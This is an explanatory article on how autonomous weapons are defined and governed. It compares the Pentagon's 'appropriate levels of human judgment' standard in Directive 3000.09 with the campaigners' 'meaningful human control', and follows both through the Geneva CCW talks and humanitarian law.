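# "Appropriate levels of human judgment" and "meaningful human control" in autonomous weapons policy

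## What are autonomous weapons, and who makes the rules for them?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, can select targets and apply force to them without further intervention by an operator. Examples include some guns that shoot down missiles heading for a ship and certain drones that circle over an area until their sensors detect an enemy radar. Governments have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014, and in November 2026 they agreed to talk for two more years. They disagree about how much people must still do once a weapon can find its own targets, and much of the disagreement has come down to a choice between the phrases "appropriate levels of human judgment" and "meaningful human control".

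### What makes a weapon autonomous

The definition above comes from the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since 2025), which adopted it in 2012 in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The department kept the definition when it revised the policy in 2023, but Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that it had removed the word "human" before "operator". The change makes little difference, since the directive defines an operator as a person.

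The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organization that promotes the law of armed conflict, starts from nearly the same description in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), as does the group of government experts that negotiates on the subject in Geneva. The June 2026 draft by the group's chair, which the law professor Aurel Sari discusses in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), covered weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operating them. In March 2026, the US Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) noted that international forums still had no agreed definition, but much of the disagreement was over details, such as whether to include "identify" as well as "select".

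An autonomous weapon strikes when its sensor measurements match a target profile that people wrote before launch. The profile might describe the shape, the heat or radar signature, or the speed and direction of a type of military vehicle. The person who activates the weapon in an area may not know which object will trigger it, or exactly when and where. A weapon can be autonomous whatever it looks like, and it does not need artificial intelligence.

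Sari's example is the Harpy, an Israeli flying munition that destroys radars. Its crew can launch it into an area without knowing where any radar is. It orbits, searches for radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defense signatures and dives on a match. If the radar stops emitting, the Harpy breaks off. People judged that active hostile radars are lawful targets, built the library and fixed how close a match must be, but the Harpy is autonomous because it selects the particular radar itself. The expert group applies the same test in its *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft that the chair revises as talks go on. Under that draft, a weapon still counts as autonomous even if a person has set the parameters of its targets.

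A remotely piloted drone may not count as an autonomous weapon, because its pilot may make every decision about targets and force, as the Turkish outlet A News explains. A "fire and forget" missile does not count either. It guides itself after launch, but a person has already chosen its target, and the Pentagon calls it semi-autonomous. The ICRC likewise holds that self-navigation, or "locking on" to a pre-defined target, does not make a weapon autonomous. It also excludes software that helps staff choose targets.

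The boundary is harder to draw for real weapons. The SPICE-250, a guided bomb made by the Israeli company Rafael, can learn the features of a type of target before a strike and compare them with the images from its camera. The user sets the policy on whether it may go on to hit secondary targets. The ICRC considers a landmine that explodes when someone comes near it a rudimentary autonomous weapon because no person selects the victim, but the Pentagon's directive excludes mines.

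The category therefore includes old, fairly uncontroversial equipment as well as the machines that alarm people. According to the ICRC, armed forces today typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with a supervisor who can intervene. It fears that these limits are weakening as armies bring AI into targeting, develop swarms and widen the range of targets. The extent of this shift is hard to establish. Activists cited in AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) say that drones able to strike independently have already been used in a few conflict zones, though not widely. Public information does not always show what part people played in an attack, so claims about a "first" fully autonomous killing deserve some caution.

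### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the public debate sorts weapons by the human's place in a "loop", the cycle of finding, choosing and striking a target. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon engages only targets that a person has selected. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets itself while a person monitors it and can stop it. With a human *out of* the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets with no further human intervention.

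These labels mislead people in two ways. A weapon with a human on the loop is still autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, which DefenseScoop quotes in *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) and which expressly includes systems supervised by an operator. And US policy does not require a human in the loop, although officials and commentators often say it does. Michael Horowitz, who headed the Pentagon office responsible for the directive, tried to correct this misconception in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025).

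The labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" also don't indicate how much the human knows or can do. A missile counts as "in the loop" even if its operator does nothing after firing it, and the supervisor of a fast defensive gun counts as "on the loop" even if the gun fires too quickly for anyone to step in.

### The legal duties in dispute

No treaty specifically governs autonomous weapons, but international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already applies to them. The states in the Geneva talks reaffirmed this in 2019. The debate centers on three duties that attackers owe to civilians. States wrote these duties into Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, and the ICRC also treats them as customary law, which binds states that never joined the protocol.

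*Distinction* requires attackers to direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Suppose enemy soldiers have taken over some utility trucks, and a commander activates a weapon that targets vehicles of that shape. The ICRC worries that similar trucks full of fleeing civilians would also trigger it. A tank or a warship is less of a problem because it is military by nature and looks like little else.

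*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Destroying a radar gives the attacker much the same advantage whether it stands on an empty hillside or next to an apartment block, but the strike near the apartment block could kill many more people. A weapon that responds only to radar signals would not detect the difference.

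*Precautions* are the feasible steps attackers must take to spare civilians, such as verifying the target and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. If two weapons would serve a commander equally well, the ICRC thinks the law may require using the one that lets someone abort the attack when a bus pulls up beside the target, rather than the one that strikes too fast for anyone to intervene.

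All of this is harder when the targets are people. A soldier laying down a rifle and a soldier about to raise one may look alike to a sensor, yet the law protects the first if he is surrendering. For this reason the ICRC wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people, ban those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict, and restrict the rest. By contrast, the US government argued in a 2018 white paper, summarized by the Congressional Research Service, that automated targeting can let weapons hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. The two claims are at least partly compatible, because a weapon could be very accurate against radars but very poor at recognizing surrender.

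There is also a more technical, underlying disagreement about when someone must make these judgments. Each duty requires knowledge of a particular target in a particular place, which the user of an autonomous weapon lacks at launch. The ICRC holds that the attack begins at activation, so commanders must be satisfied at that moment that every strike the weapon might carry out, over the whole area and period, would be lawful. They can do this only if the weapon operates under tight limits on targets, time and place.

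Sari finds this unconvincing. He argues that the duty to verify a target applies to the specific object being attacked. An attacker may know that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether the object a sensor has just detected is a launcher or an ice-cream van. If the weapon has yet to find the object, nobody can settle that before launch. He sees three ways to comply: the weapon can hand the decision back to a person, which slows it down and defeats much of its purpose; it can perform the check itself; or it can break off whenever a check exceeds its abilities. He adds that if people had to make every legal determination before activation, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, a conclusion that the ICRC does not draw.

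Sari seems right that the ICRC's position leaves a gap in principle, but the size of that gap in practice depends on the setting. A judgment made before launch covers almost anything the weapon could hit in a stretch of sea that holds only warships, but very little of what it could hit in a city.

### The convention and its consensus rule

States have mostly debated new rules within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that covers weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. The convention is mainly a framework for its protocols, which contain the actual bans and limits. Each protocol covers one kind of weapon, such as mines, incendiary weapons or blinding lasers, and binds only the states that accept it.

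Both sides can cite the history of these protocols. In 1995 the parties banned lasers designed to blind people before armies had put them to wide use, and the ICRC cites this ban as a model for autonomous weapons. The parties restricted mines in 1980 and tightened the restrictions in 1996, but most states still found the result too weak, and in 1997 they banned anti-personnel mines outright in a separate treaty outside the CCW.

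The parties began discussing autonomous weapons at informal expert meetings in 2014 and moved in 2017 to a formal Group of Governmental Experts, where governments negotiate with one another. The group met for ten days in 2026, in March and from August 31 to September 4, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The ICRC submits working papers to the group, and Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, delivers statements.

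According to the UN's transcript (2026), the chair opened the last of those sessions by reminding delegates that their task was to formulate "by consensus" a set of elements of an instrument, "without prejudging its nature". They were to draft the contents of a possible agreement while leaving open whether it would be binding. The group adopted its final report in September 2026, but the group can only make recommendations, and only the parties can turn a recommendation into a protocol.

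The parties also decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 can block a text, even a state that would never have accepted the protocol anyway. AP's reporters inferred that any deal will probably contain only what every party can accept. The November 2026 conference, for example, ended without the commitment to binding rules that many countries wanted.

The consensus rule still has some merit. The United States and Russia are among the leading developers of AI weapons, and a protocol would leave out some of the most important militaries if both countries voted against it and then ignored it. But the rule also lets a single government hold up all the others, or refuse to accept a text until the wording is changed to suit it.

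### Two phrases for the human role

Governments struggle most with how to describe what people must do. The United States uses the standard in Directive 3000.09, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Campaigners and many states ask for "meaningful human control", which the British group Article 36 proposed in 2013. The expert group's drafts used a compromise, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* describes several states pressing to make such a requirement binding throughout a weapon's life cycle, while US delegates kept to their own wording.

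The wording matters because it could determine which weapons are lawful. For example, one possible rule would let a commander launch a munition that searches a wide area for hours, as long as the commander chose the target profile, area and time limit beforehand. Another would require that someone be able to watch and stop each strike, and the same munition would have to be redesigned or banned.

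The wording also affects who is blamed. The expert group's draft already stated that responsibility cannot pass to machines, which Stop Killer Robots welcomed in its *Box V* statement (2026). So if the munition hits a truck full of civilians, some person has to answer for it. Whether that is the commander who launched it, the supervisor who failed to stop it or nobody in particular depends on what the rule required each of them to do.

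## What does the Pentagon mean by "appropriate levels of human judgment"?

Directive 3000.09 sets conditions on how the US military designs, tests and buys weapons with autonomous functions, and it requires senior officials to approve some of those weapons. It does not ban autonomous weapons, although the Congressional Research Service notes that some news reports have claimed it does, and it does not require a person to approve each attack. The first of its conditions is "appropriate levels of human judgment". The phrase is vague by itself, so its practical meaning depends on the clauses around it and on the officials who apply them.

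### The governing sentence

The policy section of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the version of the directive that took effect that January, states that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons "will be designed to allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate ...".

"Designed to allow" describes a property of the weapon, so the duty falls on the people who build and buy it, mainly the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defense agencies. A weapon could meet the requirement even if a commander launches it without exercising that judgment. Other clauses require anyone who authorizes, directs or operates such a weapon to do so "with appropriate care" and in line with the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement. The services must also certify that they have trained operators to exercise the required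 judgment. The department's AI principles, which the directive incorporates, come closest to a direct order to exercise it, stating that personnel "will exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care". But that principle applies only to AI, and it also uses the word "appropriate".

The phrase "commanders and operators" means the judgment need not come from the person closest to the weapon. Officials reviewing a new design look for human judgment in the "envisioned planning and employment processes", so a commander who set the mission hours before launch can supply some of it.

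The drafters chose "judgment" over "control" for the standard that applies to all the weapons the policy covers. They kept "control", the stricter word, for semi-autonomous weapons. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous only if "operator control is retained over the decision to select" its targets.

The directive does not define "appropriate". Its glossary has no entry for that word or for "judgment", though it does define "state transition matrix" (a table of how a system can move from one operating state to another). The directive also contains no scale for the "levels".

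The clauses under the governing sentence are more concrete. The services must test hardware and software under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. Each weapon must complete engagements within a timeframe and geographic area "consistent with commander and operator intentions", or else break off or get further input from an operator. Operators must be able to understand the interface, see the system's status and switch functions on and off. For weapons that use AI, the department's principles also call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behavior, but no clause requires a person to monitor the system.

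Suppose a commander sends a munition to search a ten-kilometer square for enemy radars for one hour. The munition must stay inside the square and stop searching when the hour ends. This constrains engineers, because a weapon that cannot keep to such limits does not meet the requirement. But the commander decides what the limits are, and the directive sets no maximum area or duration, so a much larger area and a much longer search would satisfy the same clause if the commander intended them.

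The directive also defines failure by what commanders and operators intended. An "unintended engagement" is the use of force against people or objects that they did not mean to target, including unacceptable harm to bystanders. These clauses guard against weapons that depart from their users' intentions, and leave the law of war and the rules of engagement to determine whether those intentions are acceptable.

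### Three categories of weapon

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target, and the category largely decides how much scrutiny a weapon receives.

A *semi-autonomous* weapon is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may find and track candidates, rank the selected targets, choose when to fire and steer itself on the final approach. The 2023 text closed a loophole by defining "specific target group" to include a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. An operator who sends a missile against the column at a bridge has therefore selected a target, but one who sends it to destroy any tank of a certain type has left the selection to the missile.

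Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous depends on tactics as well as hardware. A homing missile that locks on after launch qualifies if its crew follows procedures that maximize the chance that only the chosen targets will be in view when the seeker switches on. If the crew fired the same missile into an area to hit whatever turned up, the missile would be selecting its own target.

An *operator-supervised*, or "on the loop", autonomous weapon lets operators stop it "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". That wording allows for some damage before anyone intervenes. The standard examples are the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that defends ships, and the Aegis naval air-defense system. In a submission to the United Nations, the United States said it wrote its definition of autonomous weapons to describe systems like these, which it said armed forces have used "for decades without controversy".

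The directive permits all other autonomous weapons, subject to review, and does not require that anyone be able to intervene. The department treats a weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes as autonomous for this purpose, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the review by adding a semi-autonomous mode.

These distinctions have held up reasonably well since 2012, but AI is challenging them. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that they should be updated rather than replaced.

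### The senior review

Every autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, unless its intended use falls under one of four exemptions:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people on them, or crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles, against sudden or massed attacks;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on deployment;
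- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of electronic attack, against equipment.

The two defensive exemptions cover only weapons that fire at materiel (equipment such as incoming missiles). A supervised gun that selects people as targets must go through the review even if it defends a base. Exempt weapons must still allow appropriate levels of human judgment, follow the testing rules and pass the ordinary legal review.

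The services and agencies are responsible for submitting their own weapons for review. A working group of officials from across the department advises them on whether a weapon needs the review, but only when they ask. If the services or agencies conclude that it does not, the department's acquisition rules are supposed to make them document why, before development and again before fielding.

Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer, must sign off. They work mostly from designs and plans. They must verify that the design allows appropriate human judgment, and that the weapon will keep to the intended time and area or else stop and consult an operator. The design and the concept for using it must account for risks to "non-targets",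 which would include civilians and friendly troops, and must minimize failures, tampering and hacking. The officials also need to see a preliminary legal review and plans for testing and for following the AI principles.

For the review before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research under secretary. Tests must have demonstrated that the weapon, its interface and its operators' training allow appropriate judgment and lawful use. Tests must also have assessed how the weapon performs under realistic conditions, including enemy interference, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Someone must be monitoring for changes in the environment or the data that could cause failures, and lawyers must have finished their review. The department may not develop or field the weapon without the three officials' approval.

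For major programs, "formal development" begins at a point in the acquisition process called Milestone B, so laboratories can do research and build early prototypes without the senior officials' consent. "Fielding" covers any operational use, whichever purchasing route the department has taken. A service therefore needs approval to rush a prototype to the front, but not to try it out in an exercise.

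In effect, this review is where officials decide what "appropriate" means. Courts make vague legal standards like "reasonable" usable by applying them to one case after another and publishing the decisions. The Pentagon's review could do something similar, but the public cannot see its decisions. Only federal employees and service members may sit on the working group. DefenseScoop (2023) found that in the months after the 2023 update, officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had been, were or would be subject to the process. As of 2019, the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had gone through the senior review, according to Human Rights Watch. Outsiders can't tell whether the review deterred risky proposals, the exemptions covered everything the military wanted, or the approvals were secret.

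Any one of the four officials involved in the two stages can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", which the directive does not define. The directive sets no expiry date for a waiver. A waiver lifts the approval requirements but leaves the governing sentence in place, though nobody at that level then has to verify that a weapon complies with it.

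Congress has responded by requiring reports, and the Congressional Research Service lists three such laws. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2024 requires the defense secretary to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive. The 2025 act requires an annual report through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and the 2026 act requires notice of any waiver. None of the three sets a minimum level of human judgment.

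### How the United States explained the phrase in Geneva

The fullest official explanation is *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies*, a working paper that the United States submitted to the expert group in August 2018. The paper describes "appropriate" as "a flexible term" because no fixed level of judgment suits every context. The right level can vary with the weapon, the kind of warfare and the circumstances, and even between functions of the same weapon.

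Flexibility can mean less human involvement. The paper's examples are the Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot air-defense systems, which can strike incoming projectiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner. The delegates expected more such cases as engineers improve autonomous functions. The standard for what is "appropriate" can therefore fall over time without any change to the directive.

The Patriot is an awkward example because it has accidentally shot down friendly aircraft. Elsewhere in the same paper, the delegates mention studies of these shoot-downs and conclude that operator error often causes such failures and that better training and procedures could prevent them. That conclusion is fair, and it explains why so much of the directive concerns training and interfaces. The shoot-downs also show that having people present does not guarantee human judgment if they do not understand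 what the machine is doing.

The delegates made that point central to their case against "control". They argued that an operator might control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise "little, if any, judgment" by reflexively pressing a button to approve whatever strikes the system recommends. Automation can also improve judgment, they said, by handling basic tasks so that the operator has more time to understand the situation. They cited the Air Force's collision-avoidance system, which serves the pilot's intentions by taking control of an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and then returning it to the pilot.

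The button example is persuasive. A rule that required only that a human pull the trigger would be easy to satisfy and might protect nobody. But this is only an argument that control is not sufficient, and control may still be necessary. The collision example is weaker, because hardly any pilot wants to fly into the ground, so the system doesn't have to guess what the pilot wants. When a weapon detects a truck, there may be no such certainty that its commander would want the truck destroyed.

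The button example also shows a gap in the directive. An operator who approves machine recommendations one by one is selecting the targets, at least formally, so the weapon would count as semi-autonomous. The requirement for appropriate levels of human judgment still applies, and a reflexive click ought to fail it. But semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, so senior officials would not have to check a weapon used this way, even though it is the Pentagon's own example of missing judgment.

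Commentators often summarize the American position as holding that people can exercise judgment before launch. The paper does not state this directly, but its argument depends on it. According to the delegates, sensors and computers let personnel "set the parameters for when, where, and how force is deployed" without controlling the weapon manually throughout. The delegates described a weapon that works only within the boundaries of an enemy headquarters complex, and compared its use to firing artillery at land that is itself a military objective. Another of their examples is a weapon that responds only to signals that civilian objects do not generally emit, such as those of enemy radars. They also wrote that a machine need not be able to make assessments under the law of war, because the commander "must make the legal judgments" that the law requires. If the weapon later finds its target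 alone, the commander has to make those judgments beforehand.

The Congressional Research Service similarly interprets human judgment as broad involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, which does not require manual control.

Both of the paper's examples are easy cases. Everything inside a headquarters complex may be a lawful target, and few other things resemble an active military radar. Cases are hard when lawful and unlawful targets share an area and a signature, like the utility trucks that the ICRC worries about. Although they use different terms, the United States and the ICRC both expect the user to make the legal judgment at or before activation. The ICRC wants the law to limit targets, area and duration, while the United States leaves those limits to commanders and reviewers. Sari's objection about targets the weapon has yet to find applies to both positions.

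The delegates recognized that an earlier judgment can become outdated. They pointed out that even an attack on an authorized target could be "unintended" if circumstances changed significantly between the authorization and the strike, for instance because the two sides had negotiated a ceasefire. They saw this as the reason for the rule that a weapon must finish within the intended timeframe or stop. A time limit helps by capping how old the commander's information can get, but it is a crude solution because a school bus could still arrive ten minutes after launch.

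The paper also states explicitly that the directive's wording reflects "a deliberate decision to permit weapons" that make programmed "decisions" about targeting. The delegates opposed any international standard for human-machine interaction because they expected technology to soon make it obsolete. They recommended national reviews like the Pentagon's, guided by existing law-of-war principles.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

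The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023. In its own account, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, Garamone (2023) wrote that "the core of the directive remains unchanged" and attributed the update to advances in technology and changes in the department's structure and the security environment. Human Rights Watch, a critic, agreed that the new version did not radically change the policy. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, nonetheless called it the first major update since 2012. It did so when publishing a commentary by Scharre (2023), who had led the working group that drafted the original directive.

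Both descriptions are defensible. The new text keeps the governing sentence of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), replacing only "shall" with "will", but changes many of the working clauses.

| Clause | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of testing and training | To "ensure" that weapons function as anticipated | To provide "sufficient confidence" that they do |
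| Limits on an engagement | The timeframe that the commander and operator intended | The intended timeframe, geographic area and other relevant constraints |
| Armed drone that loses its communications link | Must not select and engage new targets by itself | No equivalent clause |
| Defensive weapons exempt from senior review | Supervised weapons at staffed bases or on crewed platforms | The same, plus networked weapons located elsewhere and weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles |
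| Modified weapons | No test for when a new version needs a fresh review | New review if algorithms, missions, targets, environment or expected countermeasures differ substantially |
| Who may request a waiver | Two under secretaries "and" the chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Any one of three under secretaries "or" the vice chairman |
| Legal review under a waiver | The waiver cannot remove it | No exception in the waiver clause |

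Several changes tightened the policy. The 2012 version limited engagements in time but not in place, so a weapon could in principle have met the limit while operating in the wrong area. The rule on modified weapons suits software that developers keep updating, because a new algorithm can turn an approved weapon into a different one. The 2023 text also added the check on risks to non-targets, the monitoring after fielding, the AI principles, and a requirement that relevant personnel be able to audit and explain the technology. It created the working group and included a full-page flow chart to help program managers work out whether they need approval. These additions help explain the document's growth from 15 pages to 24, which Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023) reported.

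Other changes loosened it. In 2012 the defensive exemption covered weapons that protected people at staffed installations and on crewed platforms. Since 2023 it has also covered supervised weapons that defend unoccupied drone boats. This makes sense for a military that expects to send out many uncrewed vehicles, which would be vulnerable without fast defenses, but it lets more autonomous weapons enter service without the senior review.

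The waiver became easier to obtain, at least on paper. The 2012 wording suggests that three officials had to request it together, whereas one is now enough. The removal of the exception for legal reviews is probably less alarming than it looks, because a separate clause, which the waiver does not cover, still requires the services to conduct legal reviews of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon they acquire or modify.

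Dropping the rule on lost communications also changed less than it might seem. Under the 2012 directive, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform could not start choosing its own targets when jamming cut it off from its operator. But that rule was a condition for skipping the senior review, and a drone that broke it could apparently still go to senior officials for approval. Under the 2023 text, a drone that starts selecting targets when it loses contact has an autonomous mode, so it also needs the review. However, the 2012 version stated the expected behavior outright, and engineers now have to infer it from the categories.

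The move from "ensure" to "sufficient confidence" is harder to assess. No test can ensure how a complex system will behave in combat, so the new wording is more accurate. The 2023 glossary similarly defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and it expressly rejects the idea that the safest weapon is one that never fires. The words "sufficient" and "acceptable", like "appropriate", leave the threshold to the officials conducting the review.

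Those officials may soon work from a different text, because in June 2026 the Trump administration ordered a rewrite of the directive within 90 days (DefenseScoop, 2026). The department can reissue the directive without a vote in Congress because it is internal policy. A Senate panel has also approved draft rules on autonomous weapons, but the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes their path through the full Congress as uncertain.

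## What does "meaningful human control" require, and who asks for it?

American delegates objected to the word "control" because an operator can approve a machine's recommendations by reflex. The campaigners who proposed "meaningful human control" shared this concern, and they added the word "meaningful" partly to exclude such approval. In a briefing for British members of parliament, the campaign group Article 36 (2015) said that control must amount to more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer". Supporters of the phrase have had more trouble agreeing on what else the person must do.

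### A gap in British policy

The phrase "meaningful human control" began as a criticism of the British government. In March 2013 Lord Astor of Hever, a defense minister, promised the House of Lords that weapons "will always be under human control". But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note described an uncrewed aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports to a supervisor, who authorizes the attack. According to the note, it would be "only a small technical step" from there to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensors. The note considered this "entirely legal" if the system properly assessed the principles of the law of war, but predicted that proportionality and distinction would be very hard for a machine.

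The campaign group Article 36 argued in *Killer Robots* (2013) that the two statements were inconsistent. It released the paper on the day it hosted the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, according to its press release, *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013). The paper's main point was that a promise of "human control" rules out almost nothing, because even a fully autonomous weapon would have a human "setting certain parameters" of its mission. A minister could therefore field the aircraft in the doctrine note and still claim to have kept his promise. Thomas Nash, the group's director, warned in IBTimes UK's *Rage Against The Machines* that Britain risked "sleepwalking" into accepting such weapons unless the government explained what it meant by control.

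Article 36 needed an adjective to distinguish controlling an attack from setting a few parameters, but it did not insist on a particular one. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) quotes a 2014 memorandum in which the group gave delegates other terms for "the same or similar concepts", including "appropriate" and "human judgement". Article 36 therefore once treated something very close to the American wording as a rough synonym for its own.

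In a 2017 paper on weapon reviews, the group Article 36 called "meaningful" a placeholder, and suggested that "sufficient" would imply a bare minimum whereas "meaningful" arguably brings in concerns about human dignity. It accepted that the law requires judgment, but preferred the term "control" because it saw control as the means by which a person's judgment affects what the machine does. A commander may correctly judge that a convoy is a lawful target, but that judgment protects nobody if the weapon then strikes something else.

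### Why each attack counts

Article 36 asked for control over "individual attacks", and in 2013 it set out three requirements, which it did not claim were complete:

- *Information.* The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the reason the system has suggested a particular object, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects there.
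- *Action.* A human operator must take a positive action to start the attack.
- *Accountability.* The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

The group held that human control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out several attacks that each need their own timely consideration of the target, the setting and the likely effects. It did not demand a separate decision for every shot, because one attack can include several target objects.

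The doctrine note had treated proportionality as a difficult problem that artificial intelligence might eventually solve. Article 36 replied that AI could not solve it, because no formula determines how much civilian harm is excessive and a person has to make a moral judgment. It also argued that the law gets its force from people who could break it and repeatedly choose not to. A machine that always complied would not be making that choice, and few people would want to deploy one that was free to commit war crimes.

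If this argument is right, better technology does not weaken it, since it applies equally to a weapon that never makes mistakes. But the argument doesn't settle how close to the strike the choice must come, because a commander who decides whether to launch an autonomous weapon is also choosing whether to comply with the law.

Heather Roff and Richard Moyes made a more specific legal argument in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a briefing for delegates in Geneva. Roff was a researcher at Oxford and Arizona State University, and Moyes was the managing partner of Article 36. They pointed to Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions. They inferred that the drafters expected people to use their judgment on each attack at the tactical level, where units fight particular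 engagements, so a general's approval of a whole campaign would not be enough.

Roff and Moyes wanted to keep the meaning of "attack" from gradually widening. If commanders start to call a day-long search across a province one "attack", they can claim to have made the required judgment while knowing almost nothing about where the weapon will strike. Roff and Moyes thought it inadequate to say only that autonomous weapons must comply with existing law, because users could stretch the law's terms.

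### Who took up the phrase

The phrase soon spread beyond British politics. In 2015 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which oversees the African human rights charter, wrote that machine autonomy in selecting human targets should be subject to meaningful human control. In 2016 two UN special rapporteurs, independent experts who report to the Human Rights Council, recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons that require no such control. They were writing about the policing of assemblies, so the phrase was no longer confined to war. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, records both statements and the support of several governments in the Geneva talks.

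Scientists used the phrase too. A 2015 open letter, signed by Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and more than a thousand researchers in AI and robotics, called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The word "offensive" excludes the guns that protect ships from missiles.

### What the operator must know and do

Roff and Moyes wanted to give the phrase content that delegates could work with. They began with how people control technology in general, and arrived at four elements:

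- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent;
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use;
- timely human action, and the potential for timely intervention;
- accountability to a certain standard.

They treated predictability as depending partly on setting, since the same weapon can be predictable over open water but not in a town. Commanders become less able to foresee results as the area grows, the time lengthens and the surroundings become more complicated. Transparency means that an operator can find out what goals the system is pursuing and why it acted, through an interface designed for "the practical user" rather than an ideal one in a laboratory.

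The requirement of timely intervention is loose. "Timely" could mean picoseconds or days, depending on the technology, and for systems that act faster than people, the intervention could come from "another system, process, or human". An automatic cut-off might therefore satisfy the requirement. But Roff and Moyes did not allow a weapon to move from one attack to the next unless a person ordered it to and made a legal judgment about the new attack.

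They spread these elements over weapon design and operator training before a war, the fighting itself, and the investigations afterwards. Accountability belongs partly to the earlier periods because people behave differently if they know they will have to answer for the result. Roff proposed an analogy with the marine mammals that navies use to find mines and divers. A handler who trains or looks after the animal badly can be guilty of dereliction of duty, even though the animal acted on its own.

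In 2017 Article 36 turned the four elements into questions for government weapon reviewers. Reviewers would ask, for instance, which objects or people might match a target profile by accident, whether circumstances could change while the weapon was operating, and whether a commander could switch it off. The answers affect one another, so a weapon with a broad target profile might need to be limited to a smaller area and a shorter time. Article 36 acknowledged that its questions did not show where control becomes insufficient.

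Horowitz and Scharre started from the weapons that armies already use. Both men have worked on Directive 3000.09, and their version of meaningful human control is, unsurprisingly, the closest to American policy. They compared an operator who reflexively presses a button to fire whenever a light bulb comes on with a fighter pilot who launches a missile at an aircraft too far away to see. The pilot also depends entirely on sensors and computers, but he uses their information, and what he knows about the missile and the situation, to judge whether the shot is lawful and sensible.

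They drew three components of meaningful human control from such cases. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons. Second, they have enough information to ensure that their actions are lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context. Third, engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the military has trained its operators, so that people can control its use effectively.

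Horowitz and Scharre did not expect any one person to know everything. A pilot sent to bomb a fixed target may rely on the lawyers and staff officers who selected it, and each person is responsible for their own part. They also rejected stricter standards proposed in 2014 by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other experts. Those standards would require a commander to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, time to deliberate about the target, and a way to suspend or abort the attack rapidly. Horowitz and Scharre objected that soldiers have lacked such awareness since at least the catapult, and that even a thrown rock cannot be recalled.

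This is a good objection to using the strict standards as a definition for all weapons, but a weaker one to applying them to autonomous weapons. The person who threw the rock had at least chosen the target. An autonomous weapon takes over that choice, and a chance to abort might compensate for losing it.

### Control as a legal duty

Horowitz and Scharre noticed that supporters of "meaningful human control" had different purposes in mind for it. Some saw it as a principle for designing and using weapons that helps people obey existing law. Others saw it as a new rule, alongside distinction and proportionality, that could outlaw a weapon even if the weapon met all the other rules. Horowitz and Scharre took neither side, but Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic wanted a new legal rule.

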